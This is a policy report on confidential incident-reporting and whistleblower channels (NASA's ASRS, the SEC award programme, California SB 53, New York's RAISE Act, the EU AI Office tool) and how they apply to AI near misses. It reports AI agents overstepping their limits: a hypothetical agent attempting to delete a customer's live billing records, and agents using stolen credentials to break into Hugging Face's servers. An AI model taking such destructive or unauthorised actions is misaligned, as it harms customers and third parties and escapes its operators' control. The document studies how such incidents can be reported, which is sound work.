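|---|---|---|
| Who escapes the penalty | Everyone involved in the reported event | Only the person who reported |
| Who establishes that a report exists | The FAA, by asking NASA | The reporter, with the strip |
| Time limit for reporting | 5 days, or 15 with early notice | 10 days |
| Earlier violations | No limit | None since 1975 (later changed to none in five years) |
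| The FAA's investigation | Stops | Continues, and may end in a finding |

The change gave the strip its present importance. Before it, a pilot could benefit from a colleague's report without having filed one, and NASA had to tell the FAA whether a report existed when the FAA asked. Afterwards, pilots used the strip to prove they had filed a report, so the FAA no longer needed to ask NASA.

Eisenbraun expected that people with an earlier violation might stop reporting, since they could no longer benefit, and that several people might report the same event, since each now needed a strip. He wrote too soon to measure either effect, but the totals allow a rough check. The 17,000 reports received by June 1979 amount to about 450 a month. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study completed in January 1983, gives a total of over 32,000, which implies roughly 360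 a month after the change.

The narrower waiver may not have caused this apparent fall of a fifth. Controllers had sent 44.5% of the early reports, and in August 1981 the US government dismissed more than 11,000 controllers for striking. Reporting recovered under the narrower terms, averaging 8,841 reports a month in 2023. Much of the later growth came through the airlines, so it doesn't clearly show what individuals would do on their own.

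Few reporters need the waiver. When ASRS managers checked the FAA's queries from 1978, they found 175 that matched a report, or about 3% of a year's reports. (Eisenbraun's footnote does not make clear whether they checked all the queries or a third of them. If they checked a third, the share would be nearer 10%.) But a pilot who has just made a mistake does not know whether the FAA will find out, so he may file as a precaution. AOPA reports that about 42% of reports do not involve breaking a rule. The waiver cannot explain why people filed those, but it may explain many of the other 58%.

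Between 2001 and 2011, air traffic controllers never sent ASRS more than 1,689 direct reports in a year, according to Rosenkrans (2012) in *Voluntary Revelations*. Their employer, the FAA, introduced a separate programme under a labour agreement, with its own rules for confidential and non-punitive treatment. That programme received 8,474 reports in 2010. Local committees investigated and resolved those reports, which NASA does not do, so controllers may have valued the follow-up as much as the protection. Still, many were willing to report through their employer once it had agreed terms with them.

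Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but he considered a ban on using reports against the people who filed them essential. The evidence broadly supports him. People have to trust the recipient before they will report, and a waiver then brings in more reports from those who think they may have broken a rule.

### Where the model travelled

Hooey, who directs ASRS, counted 12 other countries with similar systems in 2021. The United Kingdom's CHIRP, one of the earliest, dates from 1982 and is run by an independent charity. Finlayson and Ims recommended a similar system for American nuclear power plants, with limited immunity for reporters and reports sent to a body outside both the regulator and the industry.

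The European Union relies more on legal duties. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, maintenance staff and others must report listed kinds of safety event within 72 hours, usually through their employer. The employer passes the reports to a national authority, which must not record individuals' names in its database. The regulation also provides for voluntary reports. Employers must not penalise staff because of a report, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. A European pilot whose employer knows who reported therefore depends on the law for protection, while an ASRS reporter who writes to NASA directly can keep the employer from finding out.

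NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for American railways, on behalf of the Federal Railroad Administration. A railway must sign an agreement before its workers can take part, and by 2022 only 23 of about 800 had done so. In its 2025 filing, NASA expected about 4,000 rail reports a year. At a similar contract cost of $3 million a year, each report would cost about $750.

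C3RS protects workers from both their employer and the regulator, while the FAA's waiver protects them only from the regulator. This would help the engineer in the billing case much more than a waived fine. But her company would first have to agree to join, and the employers whose staff most need protection may be the least willing to do so.

### What AI reporting lacks

The strip is valuable because the FAA promised in advance to honour it. AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, and no authority has offered them anything for proof that they reported a near miss. An AI company could promise not to discipline staff who produce such a receipt, as railways do under C3RS. The engineer would still have to show that a later dismissal was because of the report.

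AI has no obvious equivalent of NASA either. ASRS's analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and when AOPA described the system in about 2018, all 28 of its staff worked for a contractor rather than an airline or the FAA. Many of the people who could interpret an AI agent's logs work for the companies that build these agents. The draft SAFE scheme would not fill this gap, because its participants would run it.

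Pilots and controllers also had unions, which could refuse to take part until the terms suited them. Union members joined the committee that advised NASA. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper from about 2002, credits the committee's members with much of the system's acceptance. Few AI engineers belong to a union that could bargain for them.

Pilots are also harder to identify because so many of them file reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports in February 2026, many about events that could have happened at hundreds of airports. Staff can remove the airport's name without losing the lesson. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a report about an unusual failure may identify the company, or even the team, without naming it.

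ASRS's exclusions would also cause problems if an AI reporting system copied them. If the engineer's agent had deleted the customer's records, her report would have gone to investigators with her name on it under a rule like NASA's. An outside tester who entered a system without permission might have committed a crime, and would then lose protection too. Designers of an AI reporting system would have to decide whether to protect reporters after harm has occurred, when their evidence may matter most.

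Hooey says that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system or a means of holding anyone to account. Wei and Heim found that systems which try to serve both learning and accountability are rare, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from reporting. They suggest a separate system for each. The engineer's account of what the agent did would belong in a system like NASA's, but her complaint that the manager closed the ticket without telling the customer would have to go to someone with the power to act against the company.

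## The US SEC whistleblower programme: anonymous tips and later awards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes action against companies that mislead investors, and it pays people whose information helps it do so. A tipster can withhold their name when sending the information and still collect an award years later. Congress created the reward programme in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. By September 2023 it had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, including $279 million in a single award, according to the SEC.

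The engineer's near miss could become a securities matter if her company was selling shares and had told investors that its agents could not change a customer's live data without a person's approval. The log she read suggests that such a statement would be false, which would give the SEC a reason to investigate.

### Filing through a lawyer

Tipsters who give their names can send the SEC's tip form, Form TCR, online, by post or by fax. To be eligible for an award, they must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. That threat means little to someone whose name nobody knows, so an anonymous tipster must use a lawyer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) sets out the steps, which for the engineer would be:

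1. She completes Form TCR, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
2. The lawyer verifies her identity. According to the National Law Review, this means looking at a valid government document such as a passport.
3. The lawyer reviews the form for completeness and accuracy.
4. She gives binding consent for the SEC to see the signed form if it suspects that she knowingly lied.
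5. The lawyer submits the information on her behalf, certifies the earlier steps and accepts a legal duty to produce the signed form within seven days if the SEC asks for it on those grounds.

The SEC receives the name and contact details of an anonymous tipster's lawyer, so its investigators can put questions to the tipster through the lawyer for as long as the case lasts. NASA can no longer question a pilot once it has returned the identification strip from the pilot's report.

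A tipster who sends the SEC an unsigned letter and seeks an award only later may permanently lose the chance to get one. Tipsters have 30 days from first giving the SEC the information to meet the filing requirements, and resubmitting it after that doesn't restore eligibility. The SEC must excuse a missed deadline if the tipster met the requirements within 30 days of learning about them, or of hiring a lawyer if that came first, and the SEC's records otherwise clearly support an award.

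Telling somebody else before the SEC can also put an award at risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. The engineer could therefore damage her claim by reporting to a public database and approaching the SEC a year later.

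### The notice and the 90-day window

If the SEC wins or settles the case, it may order the company to pay a penalty, give up its profits, or both. When the total exceeds $1 million, the SEC publishes a "notice of covered action" on its website. Anyone who thinks their information led to the case then has 90 days to claim an award, and the SEC rejects later claims.

The SEC posts a notice for every action above the threshold, whether or not a tip played any part, according to its *Claim an Award* page. An employer that finds its own case on the list therefore cannot tell from the notice whether anyone, including its own staff, sent a tip. In one case, the SEC issued an order against the food company Archer-Daniels-Midland on 27 January 2026, posted the notice on 31 March and set 29 June as the last day for claims.

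Other cases take much longer. The SEC sued Abraxas Discala and four others in July 2014, obtained the qualifying judgment in March 2023 and posted the notice in May 2025. A tipster in that case would have needed to stay in contact with a lawyer, or keep checking the list, for almost 11 years.

To claim an award, the engineer would sign a second form, WB-APP, in her own name. The SEC must then verify her identity before it pays. It pays only the individual, so her lawyer cannot collect the money while she remains anonymous. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* gives the size of some awards as the reason. The SEC removed the Social Security number field from the form in December 2020.

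SEC staff evaluate the claim once all appeals in the underlying case have ended. They send a preliminary decision to the claimant, who can contest it before the SEC makes a final one. The claim form may stay in the SEC's files for more than three years.

The programme never requires a tipster to tell the public who she is. The SEC must keep secret any information that could reasonably be expected to reveal her identity, subject to exceptions in the rules, which FindLaw reproduces. The SEC may have to identify her to a defendant in a court or administrative case. It may also share her identity with the Justice Department, other regulators, state attorneys general and foreign authorities. The American bodies must keep it confidential, and the SEC decides what assurances to require from the foreign ones. If she seeks a further award for a related case, the SEC may disclose her name to another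 agency's reward programme when necessary, under the eCFR's *Procedures for determining awards based upon a related action*.

| Stage | Who can connect her with the tip | Where the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Tip and investigation | Her lawyer | The signed Form TCR in the lawyer's file |
| The SEC suspects a deliberate lie | Her lawyer and the SEC | The same form, which the lawyer must hand over |
| Claim and payment | Her lawyer and the SEC | The claim form and the identity check |
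| Later proceedings | Possibly a defendant or another agency too | The SEC's records |

The tip is anonymous until the whistleblower claims the award, when it becomes confidential. She decides whether to give the SEC her name, unless it suspects her of lying. If she thinks the risk is too great, she can let the 90-day claim period pass, and the SEC need never learn who she is.

### What a $20 million penalty would pay

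An award is between 10% and 30% of the money the authorities collect. Suppose the SEC orders the engineer's company to pay $20 million. If the company pays in full, she receives between $2 million and $6 million. If it pays $5 million and then goes bankrupt, she receives between $500,000 and $1.5 million. The $1 million threshold applies to the amount ordered, so she would still be eligible if the SEC collected only $800,000. Her award would then be at most $240,000.

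The SEC pays a whistleblower only if it collects money, however useful the tip was. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a tipster who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted the tipster an award on 30 September 2025 but made no payment, because it had not yet collected any money.

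The SEC can raise the award percentage for significant information, for help during the investigation, or because the tipster used the company's own reporting system first. It can lower the percentage if the tipster took part in the misconduct, interfered with internal reporting or waited unreasonably long to report. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement in the misconduct and none for interference. The engineer planned to take credit only after leaving the company, but if she also waited until then to report, the SEC could reduce her award. She can report at once and give her name later if she files through a lawyer.

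The SEC normally pays the full 30% if it expects the largest possible award to be no more than $5 million, which corresponds to collecting about $16.7 million, and if nothing counts against the tipster. It can still pay less if, for instance, the tipster gave only limited help. Because of the cut-off, a tipster can get more from a smaller case than from a larger one. A tipster whose case brings in $16 million would normally get $4.8 million, while the engineer would get $4 million if the SEC chose 20% of the $20 million from her case.

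Her lawyer would also take a share. The SEC expects that the vast majority of tipsters with lawyers agree to pay them a fixed percentage of any award, and that no more than 5% pay by the hour. A percentage fee makes the anonymous route affordable for someone with no savings, but it gives lawyers little reason to accept a client whose tip is unlikely to lead to a large fine.

### Dividing an award

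People who report the same misconduct together are joint whistleblowers and share an award, while those who file separately each get their own percentage. All the awards together must total between 10% and 30% of the money collected, according to FindLaw's *Amount of award*. If one of the four colleagues who also opened the log sent a separate tip, the SEC might give the engineer 15% and the colleague 5%. On $20 million, that would be $3 million and $1 million.

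The SEC publishes its award orders with identifying details removed. An order dated 10 October 2024 granted about $12 million to joint whistleblowers. According to the SEC's summary, they met enforcement staff many times, and their information led the SEC to widen its investigation and the charges. Some suffered hardships because they had reported. The summary does not name the whistleblowers or the company, or give each person's share.

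When tipsters compete for an award, the SEC often focuses on how significant each person's information was and when it arrived. The SEC's lists of its largest awards and largest totals per case suggest that the results can be unequal. In September 2021 one award was $110 million of the $114 million paid in a case. In March 2018 the largest award in another case was $50 million of $83 million. In August 2023 the SEC paid a total of $104 million in a case, but none of the awards was among the ten largest, the smallest of which was $37 million, so the SEC must have divided the money among at least three awards.

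Bug hunters and AI researchers who find the same flaw independently need a similar method for dividing credit. An advantage of the SEC's approach is that staff can compare what each tip contributed to an actual investigation. But the credit is private, so an award order would not help the engineer show a future employer what she had done unless she also produced her correspondence with the SEC, which would give up the secrecy the order preserved.

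### More tips, smaller awards

In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, 8% more than the year before according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. It awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, down from $255 million in fiscal 2024. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports 47 awards for fiscal 2024, so the number of recipients hardly changed, but the average award fell from about $5.4 million to about $1.3 million.

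A few very large cases explain much of the difference. In July and August 2024, the SEC awarded $37 million and $98 million in two cases, together more than half of that year's total. Fiscal 2026 was better for tipsters, with 65 awards worth over $158 million, but the money was again concentrated. Wang (2026) reported in August, in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded by then.

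The SEC's rules allow an anonymous tipster to be paid, but its report for fiscal 2025 does not give the share of tips that were anonymous or compare how often anonymous and named tipsters win awards. The published figures therefore don't show how many people have used the anonymous route or whether it puts them at a disadvantage.

Two individuals sent approximately 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and the same two had sent over 14,000 the year before. Without them, the number of tips rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000, so the overall 8% increase greatly understates the growth in reporting by everyone else. The SEC does not explain why the two sent so many, and people also send large numbers of complaints to services that offer no reward. Still, a possible multimillion-dollar payment gives someone a reason to report every company they can think of and hope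 that one of the tips matches a case.

The SEC's main defence applies when people claim awards. It can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection between the tip and the case. It barred five claimants in fiscal 2025 but does not say whether they included either of the two prolific tipsters. Because the rule counts award claims, sending thousands of useless tips does not by itself trigger it. Under a separate rule in the eCFR, a tipster who knowingly makes a materially false statement can lose eligibility for an award.

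Most award claims fail for reasons that do not suggest bad faith. In fiscal 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people, nearly six times as many as received awards. Common reasons were that the SEC had already asked the person about the matter, the information was not original, or investigators never used it.

The SEC can enforce a ban only if it knows whom it is banning. This is less of a problem with anonymous tipsters who want a reward, because a lawyer has to check and certify each tip. An AI reporting system that paid rewards without such an intermediary would need another way to stop one person from filing thousands of reports under different names.

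### Do rewards improve the information?

The SEC's totals do not show what people would have reported without the prospect of money. Researchers have learned more about how rewards affect reporting from the False Claims Act, an older American law that lets private individuals sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and False Claims Act rewards are often available. They exposed 14% in industries where such rewards were unavailable. The study found no sign that the rewards produced more frivolous suits. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the sample contains only frauds that somebody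 discovered, so the 27-point gap does not isolate the effect of the rewards.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines changes in the strength of the incentives under the same Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations, and a larger share of suits that the government joined or that ended in a settlement. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, those shares should have fallen.

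*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which rewards made participants more likely to report wrongdoing by their group's manager and did little to weaken their other motives. Exposure to public judgement discouraged reporting when the public was less likely to understand the harm. Outsiders may not see the importance of an AI near miss for months, so this result supports keeping a reporter's name private at first.

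Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that rewards bring in useful information that would otherwise stay hidden. They are weaker evidence about AI reports. A False Claims Act plaintiff has to prepare a lawsuit, which deters people with nothing to offer, whereas anyone can send the SEC a tip in a few minutes. AI tools also now make it easy to write thousands of plausible flaw reports.

### The limits for AI reports

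The engineer could use the programme only because, in this version of the story, her company had made a false statement to investors. If it had promised them nothing about live data, there would be no securities violation, and so no fine or award, even though the customer would be in the same danger. For most near misses she would have to use other channels, including any that Congress creates through its AI whistleblower bills.

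Awards also rise with the size of the fine, which may have little to do with the value of a safety report. A warning that prevents an accident could produce no fine, while a report made after a serious loss could earn millions. The money available for awards depends on enforcement policy too. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026 across all its cases, including those without a tipster.

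The programme also does little to help others learn about the flaw. An SEC investigator would use the engineer's account to build a case, which might take years, and the award rules don't require the SEC to warn the customer or other developers.

Even where the programme fits, the engineer has to trust her lawyer with the only link between her and the tip. The signed form in the lawyer's file is stronger evidence than a pilot's strip because it contains her account as well as her signature. It is also more dangerous if stolen. Lawyers have a professional duty to keep clients' secrets, but American courts generally do not treat a client's identity as privileged, so a judge might order the lawyer to reveal it. The lawyer may also retire or close the firm during the years before a notice appears. The engineer could keep her own signed copy as a backup, but it would be as dangerous to her as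 the lawyer's.

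## Legal reporting channels for people inside AI companies

Most AI near misses involve no securities fraud, so an employee who wants to report one usually needs a channel other than the SEC. California, New York and the European Union now each offer one for people inside AI companies, and Congress has considered bills to protect them. None of these channels pays for reports. Some let the reporter stay anonymous and still receive replies. It is less clear what happens if an employer identifies the reporter.

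### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on large ones, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research institute LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. The law probably covers more companies now because of newer models.

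Under *California § 1107.1*, reproduced by Counsel Stack, each large developer must run an internal process through which certain employees can report anonymously. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused.

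To send monthly updates to an anonymous reporter, the company needs a way to reach her, such as a mailbox that she opens with a code. The law lets the company choose the method. It also doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter, and LawAI expects that companies will often be able to. The risk is greater if the company lets only a few people use the channel, because fewer people could have written the report.

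The law guarantees access only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition might cover most people who work on safety or security, or only a small team, and a court may have to decide. Covered employees can report a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The engineer's near miss, in which her agent tried to delete one customer's billing records, falls far short of that threshold.

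She could still report a breach of SB 53. If her company's published safety framework promised a review of such events and the company skipped it, that would be a violation even though the near miss was not. An older section of California's Labor Code protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to investigate it. It would also protect an employee who told the state that her company had missed the deadline, normally 15 days, for reporting a critical safety incident. AI companies often hire contractors to test models, but contractors generally have neither protection.

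Outside the company, a covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not requiring the state's channels to provide anonymity or confidentiality. The older statute behind the Attorney General's telephone hotline partly fills this gap by requiring staff to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees, which should give the first official indication of how many people use this route.

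SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports in good faith but turns out to be wrong. A covered employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she had "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is a stricter test. Someone who honestly misread a test result could therefore report properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismissed her.

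An employee who qualifies can sue for damages and legal fees, and can ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant the order, the judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking up. The lawsuit is the main deterrent, since the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

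### New York's portal and the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, barred retaliation against employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's Attorney General. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 removed these whistleblower protections. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

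Individuals can still report critical safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must accept reports from both developers and the public. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The act exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so an employer could not obtain one that way, but it does not promise the reporter anonymity or a reply.

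New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, is broader than California's, so the loss of the special section matters less. Section 740 covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as violations of law, and LawAI notes that a threat of significant harm to a single person can be enough. Amendments in 2021 extended it to former employees and some independent contractors, according to JD Supra. If the engineer's customer had been a hospital and the agent had tried to delete patients' drug records, section 740 would probably have protected her report, while SB 53's threshold of 50 people might have excluded it.

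Section 740 normally requires an employee to raise the problem with her employer before going to a public body, so the employer learns who is reporting it. Hogan Lovells lists exceptions, including one for an employee who reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the problem and won't correct it. The engineer's manager had closed the ticket, so she could probably have gone straight to the state.

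On 17 September 2026 New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report conduct in the development of AI products that may break state or federal law. Her office's alert directs them to a whistleblower portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The engineer could argue that giving an agent unchecked access to live records breaches the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security. Two months later James's office set up a unit to enforce the law on AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

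The portal itself launched earlier, in October 2019, according to *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* (Maimin and McGee, 2019). At that time, according to the law firm Cadwalader, an anonymous reporter had to connect through Tor, a browser that hides the user's network address, and received a unique code for exchanging messages with the office. If the portal still works this way, the engineer could use the code as a receipt.

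### The EU AI Office's tool

The European Commission opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025 for its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. People who work for or with a model's provider can anonymously report a suspected breach in any official EU language. They can then read updates and answer the office's questions through an encrypted inbox.

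Like California's channels, the tool is mainly for reporting breaches of law. The engineer could use it if, for example, her company had failed to assess risks that the AI Act required it to assess, but a near miss alone does not show such a failure.

The tool opened more than eight months before its users had full legal protection. The EU's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. The directive applies through member states' own laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco could report to Brussels but would probably have to rely on California law if her employer fired her for it.

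### Proposals in Washington

No federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who warn about AI dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes three proposals that were before Congress in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the first, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending the protections to contractors. The third, the Great American AI Act, is a broader draft with its own whistleblower provisions.

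Grassley's bill would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would cover reports made inside the company or to the government. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed before a dispute to keep claims under the bill out of court. It would not create an anonymous reporting channel or a reward.

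The White House has also begun work on incident reporting by companies. In October 2026, the White House AI task force put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for AI labs to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). This process would not help an employee whose company chose not to report an incident.

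| Channel | Status | Can the reporter be anonymous? | Does anyone reply? | Protection if identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 company channel | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Monthly updates | Yes, with reasonable cause for the report |
| California Attorney General | In force | SB 53 doesn't guarantee it | Not required | Yes, with reasonable cause for the report |
| New York portal | Open since October 2019 | Yes | Yes, using a code (as launched) | Under section 740, if its conditions are met |
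| RAISE Act reporting office | From January 2027 | Not guaranteed | Not required | Only under other laws |
| EU AI Office tool | Open since November 2025 | Yes | Yes, through an inbox | Under the directive, where it applies |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in May 2025 | Creates no channel | No | Yes, if enacted |

### Proving retaliation after an anonymous report

Suppose the engineer reports through the New York portal without giving her name, and her company dismisses her two months later. The manager says her work had got worse. She believes he looked up who had opened the log and guessed that she wrote the report.

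American laws generally forbid an employer to punish someone *because* she reported. Section 740 uses that word, as quoted in Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021), and SB 53 similarly bars retaliation "for disclosing" information. A manager who did not know that she had reported anything cannot have dismissed her because of it. The federal rules for complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report corporate fraud, explicitly require the worker to show that the employer knew or suspected that she had reported.

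If the engineer's anonymity holds, nobody can retaliate against her for the report. If it fails, she may have to prove that the company knew she was the reporter, and the company probably has the best evidence. That evidence might include a message in which the manager asks for a list of everyone who opened the log, or a sudden change in her performance reviews the week after investigators called. But she may see such documents only after she files a lawsuit. An employee who had signed her report could show that the company knew by producing the email in which it acknowledged the report.

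SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to link her dismissal to her report, but she still needs some evidence that the company at least suspected her of making it. She has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. If she does, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Legal protection can apply even when an employer only suspects that a worker reported. In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe* (1994), a federal appeals court held that a company could be liable for dismissing a worker it suspected of complaining to the workplace-safety regulator. California's older whistleblower section also forbids retaliation based on an employer's belief that someone has reported or may report. The new section in SB 53 lacks this language about belief, but it leaves the older section in force.

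As soon as she sensed trouble, the engineer could also tell the company that she wrote the report. The company could then no longer deny knowing that she was the reporter, which would help her in a dispute over anything that happened afterwards. But she would give up her anonymity when she most needed it.

Under Article 6(3) of EU Directive 2019/1937, people who report anonymously and suffer retaliation after being identified are entitled to the same protection as people who gave their names. To qualify, they must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the directive's scope, and have used one of the permitted reporting routes.

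Under Article 21(5), the worker must establish that she made a report and that she suffered some detriment, such as dismissal. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds. So the engineer would not have to begin by proving what her manager knew. The company could still respond that nobody there knew who wrote the report, but it would have to produce the evidence.

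She would still have to prove that the report was hers. If the company dismissed all five people who had opened the log, each of them could claim to have written it. The code from an anonymous portal would help her, because whoever runs the portal could confirm that the holder of the code had access to a report that arrived before the dismissals. An anonymous reporter may therefore need this kind of receipt to use the protection that Article 6(3) gives her, as well as to claim credit later.

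However, the directive does not guarantee her a channel, because Article 6(2) lets each member state decide whether companies and public authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone whose national authority refuses them might still be able to use the AI Office's tool, but only for matters that the office handles.

Retaliation can also be hard to prove when the employer knows who raised the concern. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. OpenAI knew about her objections, but that doesn't establish that it dismissed her because of them.

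### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute over contact with an outside investigator led to three more departures from OpenAI that autumn. In July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed a break-in in which its agents used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

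According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside safety group. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

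Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust, but gave no further details.

Korbak wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no other explanation. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

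An outsider who hasn't seen the messages and the policies can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule on handling information while improving safety.

An anonymous channel would have helped Korbak little in his conversations with METR, because investigators need to know whom they are talking to and he regarded the conversations as ordinary work. If he had sent METR the same material anonymously, OpenAI might have traced it to him through its access records, and the secrecy would have made him look more like a leaker.

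SB 53 would not clearly have protected the exchange either. It covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, and METR is none of these. LawAI also points out that the act gives outside evaluators no protection from retaliation.

SB 53's internal process could have helped if one of the three had instead wanted to report that managers were ignoring a catastrophic risk. It should have brought the report to OpenAI's directors within about three months, without the reporter's name. The process might also help those who stayed. The dismissed researchers wrote that the company's communications about their case had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Those colleagues could send a warning anonymously, but they would first have to believe that OpenAI would not try to identify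 them.

If the three sued for retaliation, they could easily show that OpenAI knew about their contact with METR, because the company objected partly to that contact. They would still have to argue that the law protected it and that the breach of policy was not the real reason for their dismissals. If the engineer reported anonymously, she might have to argue the same points and also prove that her company suspected her of making the report.

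### Wider protection and the case for confidentiality

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to protect warnings about dangers that are not yet illegal. Their first example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them silent. Laws that protect reports of crimes did not help them because the dangers they feared were not crimes.

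Sayidali and colleagues then imagine an employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body beforehand. It is unclear whether current law would protect that person, since there may not have been a violation yet. Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues respond to the worry that this standard is too loose by noting that federal employees have worked under it for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

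This is a good argument for lowering SB 53's threshold, because an employee who sees an early sign of trouble can rarely tell whether it might kill more than 50 people. But the wider standard would probably still exclude the engineer's original report, because lost billing records don't endanger anyone's health. An anonymous reporter would also have to show that her employer suspected her, unless Congress added a presumption like Europe's.

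Companies have serious reasons for wanting confidentiality. Safety staff know which weaknesses the company has not yet fixed, how its monitoring works, and what customers' private records contain. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help somebody repeat the escape. In its statement about the three researchers, OpenAI said that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. The New York legislature accepted part of the case for confidentiality when it let developers remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents that the RAISE Act requires them to publish.

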